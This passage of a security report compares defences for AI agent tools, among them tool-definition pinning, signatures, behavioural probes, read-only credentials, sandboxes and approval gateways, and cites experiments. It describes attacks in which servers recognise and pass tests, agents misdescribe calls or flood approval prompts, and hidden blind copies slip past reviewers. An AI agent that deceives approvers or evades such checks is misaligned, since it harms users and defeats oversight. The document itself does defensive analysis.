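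ProbeID would also have missed some of these changes. When the researchers applied a limit based on at most 32 tests per tool to the final set of answers, ProbeID refused four tools. Three were among the seven tools with real changes, and the fourth had a timeout in the test setup. Three of the four changes ProbeID missed were in tools with only one recorded test.

A server that recognises the tests can avoid detection by answering them correctly and misbehaving otherwise. Choosing tests at random and keeping them secret makes this harder. But in the agent experiment, ProbeID repeated a tool's whole set of tests at each check, so a malicious server could have recorded them once and answered the same calls correctly afterwards. The researchers exclude attackers who observe the tests and adapt, and their altered servers did not try to tell tests from ordinary use.

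Even if a server doesn't detect the tests, its answers may not show everything it does. The postmark-mcp server returned the same success message before and after it began copying emails. Testing an email tool also means sending emails, unless the tests run in a safe copy of the service. With a remote server, the supplier would normally have to provide that copy, and would then know which calls were tests.

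### The remedies compared

| Remedy | False label at first approval | Definition change | Behaviour change under the same definition | Compromised publisher who can still sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory review | Finds missing labels and some false ones | OpenAI checks it before use; Anthropic lets it go live | Usually misses it | Usually treats the change as an ordinary update |
| Pinning the definition | Misses it and stores the false label | Detects it if the fingerprint includes the field | Misses it | Detects a new definition but not new code |
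| Signed definition (ETDI) | Confirms who signed the label, not whether it is true | Detects it and asks again | Misses it unless the permissions or API contract change | Accepts the signature; asks only if the definition or version changes |
| Signed local package, as planned for Windows | Misses it unless testing reveals it | Forbids it while the server is running | Detects altered files but accepts a signed update | Accepts a signed update |
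| ProbeID | Misses it, because it doesn't compare answers with labels | Misses it unless the answers also change | Detects it if a test triggers it and the answer shows it | The same, because it doesn't rely on signatures |

Host makers could largely solve definition changes with pinning, since normalised definitions are short and comparing them takes little compute. The main difficulty is getting people to read the questions they are asked when a definition changes. False labels at first approval are harder to address, because most of these remedies only compare a tool with what was approved. Only directory review tries to check whether a label is true, and its tests can show that a read-only label is false but can't prove it true for every input.

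Using several remedies together closes some of these gaps. A signature would let a host reject an impostor who copied a well-known supplier's tool, and a pin would detect a later change to the definition by the real supplier. Neither would reveal new code on a remote server. The host would need ProbeID or something like it to detect that, and even then a hidden copy of an email could go unnoticed.

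A compromised supplier is especially hard to guard against because the person is likely to trust its signature. Suppose an attacker takes over the note-keeping supplier and releases a new version of `search_notes` that sends copies of notes elsewhere. ETDI would prompt the person to approve the new version, but the prompt would show a familiar supplier, a valid signature and the same permissions as before. Revoking the supplier's key would help only after someone discovered the attack.

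## Permissions and approvals that do not depend on the tool's label

If an attacker takes over the note-keeping supplier, a valid signature will not stop the new `search_notes` from copying notes elsewhere. But the tool's server still needs a password or key to reach the person's data, a network connection to send anything out, and the operating system's permission to change files. The person or their company can restrict all three without knowing whether the tool's definition is true.

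Let C be the set of effects that remain possible under such restrictions. B₁ ⊆ C whatever the supplier's code does. If C lies within A, the set of effects that the host may allow without asking, the host can skip the dialog without relying on the label. If C includes effects outside A, the restrictions still limit the damage, but the host has to ask about those effects. The person's answer protects them only if it applies to the exact call that runs.

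### Credentials that can only read

A credential is the key or password with which a server logs in to a service on someone's behalf. Suppose the person's company keeps the notes in a database, and the note-keeping server logs in with a credential that allows only reading. When `search_notes` tries to delete a duplicate, the database rejects the request. The read-only label is now accurate, at least for the database, because the company's own system enforces it.

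The code can still read every note the credential covers and send it to an outside address. The restriction also fails if the supplier stores the notes, because the supplier would then be enforcing a limit on its own code.

The salary tool in the Fudan study was described as running queries "safely" but accepted any SQL command. A read-only database login would let it look up salaries but not change them.

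MongoDB, a database company, recommends that users of its MCP server turn on the server's read-only mode, which is off by default, and also log in as a read-only database user. The login is a useful second protection because the read-only mode is part of the server's code and can have bugs. DBHub's read-only mode had one that a read-only login should have made harmless. MongoDB's sample settings also request the latest version of the server, so the code can change with each release, but the login's limits stay the same.

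GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes fine-grained tokens, for which the person chooses an expiry date, one account or organisation, the repositories covered and, for each type of data, whether the token can only read or also write. According to GitHub (2026), its MCP server shows the model every tool when using such a token, and GitHub's own systems enforce the permissions, so the model may try to create a repository and be refused. With an older "classic" token, the server hides the tools that the token can't use. Hiding them avoids wasted calls, but only the check by GitHub's systems would still limit a hostile server.

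GitHub's permission levels are read, write and admin, with no level for adding things without deleting them. A GitHub token can therefore enforce a tool's read-only label, but not a non-destructive label.

### GitHub's read-only mode

GitHub's MCP server also has a read-only mode, which removes all tools that can write. In Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), a developer tested this mode by sending the server a request to create a repository. The server replied that it had no such tool.

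The developer also read the code and found that the mode keeps only tools whose `readOnlyHint` is true. It drops tools without labels, so if a label is forgotten, the user loses a function but no harm is done. If a GitHub programmer mistakenly labelled a tool that can write data as read-only, though, the tool would stay available. The mode therefore protects against a model that makes mistakes or follows planted instructions, but it still depends on the label, so the developer suggests combining it with a fine-grained token. In a stranger's server, the same mode would be only as reliable as the stranger's labels.

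Morrow (2026), in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, reports that roughly 17% of users turned the mode on. Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post gives the same figure, but Morrow contributed to that post, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither source explains how GitHub counted users. Some of the other 83% may need write access, and others may limit access through their tokens. However, Morrow says most people kept the server's default settings, although changing them took only a small edit. He also found that many users stored their tokens in plain text where their agents could reach them, and that these tokens were often long-lived and had more permissions than necessary.

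### Confining local servers

A person can also restrict the program itself by running it in a sandbox. In VS Code, the sandbox works only on macOS and Linux, and the person has to turn it on separately for each local server. If the PDF tool that was labeled as converting local files but uploaded them had run in a sandbox with no permitted domains, the upload would have failed, and the person would have found out that the tool needed an outside service.

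A host's sandbox may not cover MCP servers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and confines the shell commands that the agent runs. Local MCP servers run outside it. A user who turns the sandbox on could easily assume that it covers those servers too.

GitHub's Copilot adds protection for credentials by giving sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the person's real GitHub login. A local program inserts the real login only for approved destinations, and a command that tries to send it anywhere else sends only the placeholder. But outbound internet access is on by default, so a command can still send out any file it can read.

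Network limits restrict where a tool can send data, so they don't block unwanted messages to a permitted destination. The postmark-mcp server, for instance, sent its unwanted copies through the one service it needed. Remote servers are harder to restrict because they run outside the person's sandbox. Docker explains that its own sandboxes only connect to them. The person can cut that connection or limit what the host sends over it, but can't confine code on the supplier's machine.

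### Approving one exact call

Some agents need credentials that let them send email or make payments. The host then has to request a person's approval, and the narrowest approval it can offer covers a single call. However, displaying a call in a dialog doesn't guarantee that the same call will run. The software may record only that the person said yes, and the text in the dialog may come from the agent.

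*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) starts from a European rule for online payments. The code a payer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee on the screen, and a change to either makes the code invalid. The paper extends this idea to agents and lists seven properties an approval should have.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1, agent independence | The agent cannot read, forge, answer, cover up or reuse the approval |
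| P2, effect binding | Only the call that the person approved can run |
| P3, freshness and single use | The approval expires and allows at most one execution |
| P4, trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the display from the call, different calls never look the same, and any text from the agent is marked as untrusted |
| P5, non-repudiation | An outsider can verify that the person's device signed this call |
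| P6, scope integrity | Permission for similar calls covers only the inputs that the person left open, within fixed limits |
| P7, flood resistance | The agent cannot get its way by asking again and again |

Their gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), runs on a separate machine between the agent and its tools. It handles a call in five steps.

1. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, Δ, which includes the tool, every input, the person, the session and an expiry time. It then calculates a fingerprint, h = SHA-256(Δ).
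2. A policy file on the gateway determines whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the person. The owner of the gateway classifies the tools in this file, so the decision doesn't depend on the supplier's labels.
3. If the person has to decide, the gateway stores Δ and shows a card built from it on the person's phone. The agent never handles the card.
4. If the person agrees, the phone signs a message that contains h and a number that is valid only once.
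5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent sends the call again with different inputs, the gateway refuses it.

The researchers compared ASU with weaker designs in 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test of agent security. Scripted attacks that changed or reused something after approval always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to a particular call, and never succeeded against ASU. The ASU result is almost true by definition, since the gateway runs only what it stored.

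The display matters when the agent lies about what it is doing. In the AgentDojo test, such attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% when the gateway wrote it. But the approver in this comparison was a simulation that checked every detail against the user's task. With a simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time with ASU's card. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5%, so a cautious host would leave it out.

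Kodathala and colleagues also asked 15 language models to approve or refuse calls, since some agents already let a model decide. The models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown ASU's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests. Dummy text in the test emails caused most of these refusals, and without them the rate was about 2%. No people took part in any of the tests, so the results don't show how often a person would catch the same attacks.

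ASU had clear limits even in simulation. With its cap on repeated requests, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, down from 100%, because a simulated person who sometimes misses things had several chances to make a mistake. ASU also can't stop what its policy allows, so ten payments of $50 all went through without a request for approval when the policy had no limit on their total. An option to approve similar calls helped an attentive approver, but with a careless one it raised the success of one attack from 30% to 70%.

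The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted dialog on the agent's own computer did as well as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the dialog lacked the option to approve similar calls. However, the attacker never controlled the computer's display in these tests, and a separate phone should help in that situation. The phone's signature also gives the person proof of what they approved.

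The same team audited ten software packages that run agents or help developers build them. They could measure whether the approved call stayed fixed for eight approval mechanisms. Three kept it fixed, one did so partly and four did not. None of the seven packages they could test for flooding limited the number of requests, and none of the ten appeared to produce a record that an outsider could verify. The audit did not include Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, so it is better evidence about the tools developers build with than about the applications most people use.

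### An extra copy of an approved email

In an example from the same study, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, but all 15 refused when they saw ASU's card, which listed both recipients.

The card could show the copy because the copy was one of the call's inputs. But a remote server can add a copy after the call has left the gateway. Suppose the person wants to send a customer a reminder about an unpaid invoice.

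| | The agent adds the copy | The server adds the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Call that reaches the gateway | To the customer, with a blind copy to an outside address | To the customer |
| Recipients on the card | Both | The customer |
| Likely answer | No | Yes |
| Call that the gateway forwards | None | Exactly the one that the person approved |
| Who gets the email | Nobody | The customer and the outside address |

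All seven properties can hold in the right-hand column. The person read an accurate card, the phone signed the right call, and the gateway forwarded it once and unchanged. The name "effect binding" is slightly misleading because the gateway calculates Δ from the call. Δ therefore describes the effect the agent requested, but the server determines the actual effect, B₁.

Restricting recipients at the service that delivers the email would help. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets a company limit an email credential to certain recipients, including those in the CC and BCC fields. If the server had to use a credential that covered only the company's customers, AWS would refuse to send to the outside address whatever the server's code did. Checking the finished email would be less reliable because, according to AWS, the To, Cc and Bcc lines are only for display, and a separate envelope contains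 the addresses used for delivery.

The recipient limit covers only email sent with that credential. A remote server also has the text of the reminder and can send it to anyone over its own connection, so the company has to trust the supplier with the text. If the server ran locally, the company could combine the recipient limit with a sandbox that allows connections only to the email service, and the text could then reach only customers.

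### Approving the effect instead of the request

An approved call can also have an effect the person didn't expect when the server is honest. Zhang's *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) calls this stale consent, as when a person approves an email to a mailing list and the list gains new members before the email goes out. Zhang tested 1,377 calls proposed by language models in four simulated settings. When the person approved the tool, the session or the inputs, 7.8% of the calls had a broader effect that was unsafe. The settings included data that changes between approval and execution, so the share in ordinary use could be quite different.

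Zhang's program, EffectGuard, first does a trial run to find out what the call would do. The person approves that result, such as the full list of addresses, and the program checks it again just before the call runs. None of the unsafe effects got through. But the protection depends on the trial run reporting the effects truthfully, so a dishonest server could presumably show one result in the trial and produce another afterwards.

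A program could instead try to work out the effects by analysing the code. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, does this for the shell commands that coding agents run. Ideally, a display would show every effect relevant to security, such as deleting files or contacting an outside address. Since no program can fully analyse all code, Weng's display shows what the analyser can establish and marks everything else as "uninspectable", so that it never presents an unknown action as safe.

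Weng's prototype only partly fulfills this promise, because it runs some commands from trusted programs without asking for approval. Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands.

| Result | 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs | 28,798 examples of normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Flagged only for a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Ran without a question | 10.0% | 4.1% |

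The "uninspectable" mark was more common on normal commands than on harmful ones, so a person who saw it would learn little about the danger. The specific warnings were more informative. All the harmful commands that ran without a question used programs on the analyser's trusted list. Shortening the list would let fewer of them through but produce even more questions about normal work. Weng concludes that an analyser that looks only at commands can't avoid this trade-off.

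The prototype also assumes that the agent can't bypass the analyser or alter the display, but it doesn't implement protections against either. The limitations are worse for remote MCP tools because the analyser has no code to read. An accurate display could show the exact request, but it would have to mark the server's behaviour as uninspectable on nearly every call.

### What these controls cost

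Restricted credentials take effort to set up. To create a fine-grained GitHub token, a person works through a form that lists 20 permissions just for their account, and an organisation may also have to approve the token. GitHub supports links that fill in the form in advance. A supplier could publish a link that requests only the permissions its server needs, but the person should still read the filled-in form, because the supplier chose the permissions.

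Fine-grained tokens don't support some tasks, such as contributing to a public project where the person isn't a member or using several organisations at once. Someone who needs to do these things has to use a classic token, which covers all the repositories they can access. Other services may offer only a single key with full access. In that case, a person can create a separate account with fewer rights, if the service allows it, or put a gateway in front of the service.

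Restrictions also remove useful functions. A note-keeping server with a read-only credential can't save a note. MongoDB suggests limited write access for development work and for test databases without critical data. GitHub warns that network limits can interfere with installing packages and calling outside services. A recipient limit would block the first email to a new customer until someone added the address.

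More detailed questions take people longer to answer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
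| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact inputs, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing exact inputs seems to help, though with only 20 people per display, some of the difference could be chance. People still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. In about two-thirds of the unsafe requests, the problem lay in earlier steps. In one case, the exact inputs for sending a file to an approved auditor looked fine, but the agent had already filled the file with data that the user had said not to send.

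The two fuller displays did better, but people found them much more demanding and took about twice as long as with the short description. Half a minute is reasonable for a payment or a deletion, but few people would spend that long on every search. It therefore makes sense to use a read-only credential for searches and ask detailed questions only about calls that can change something.
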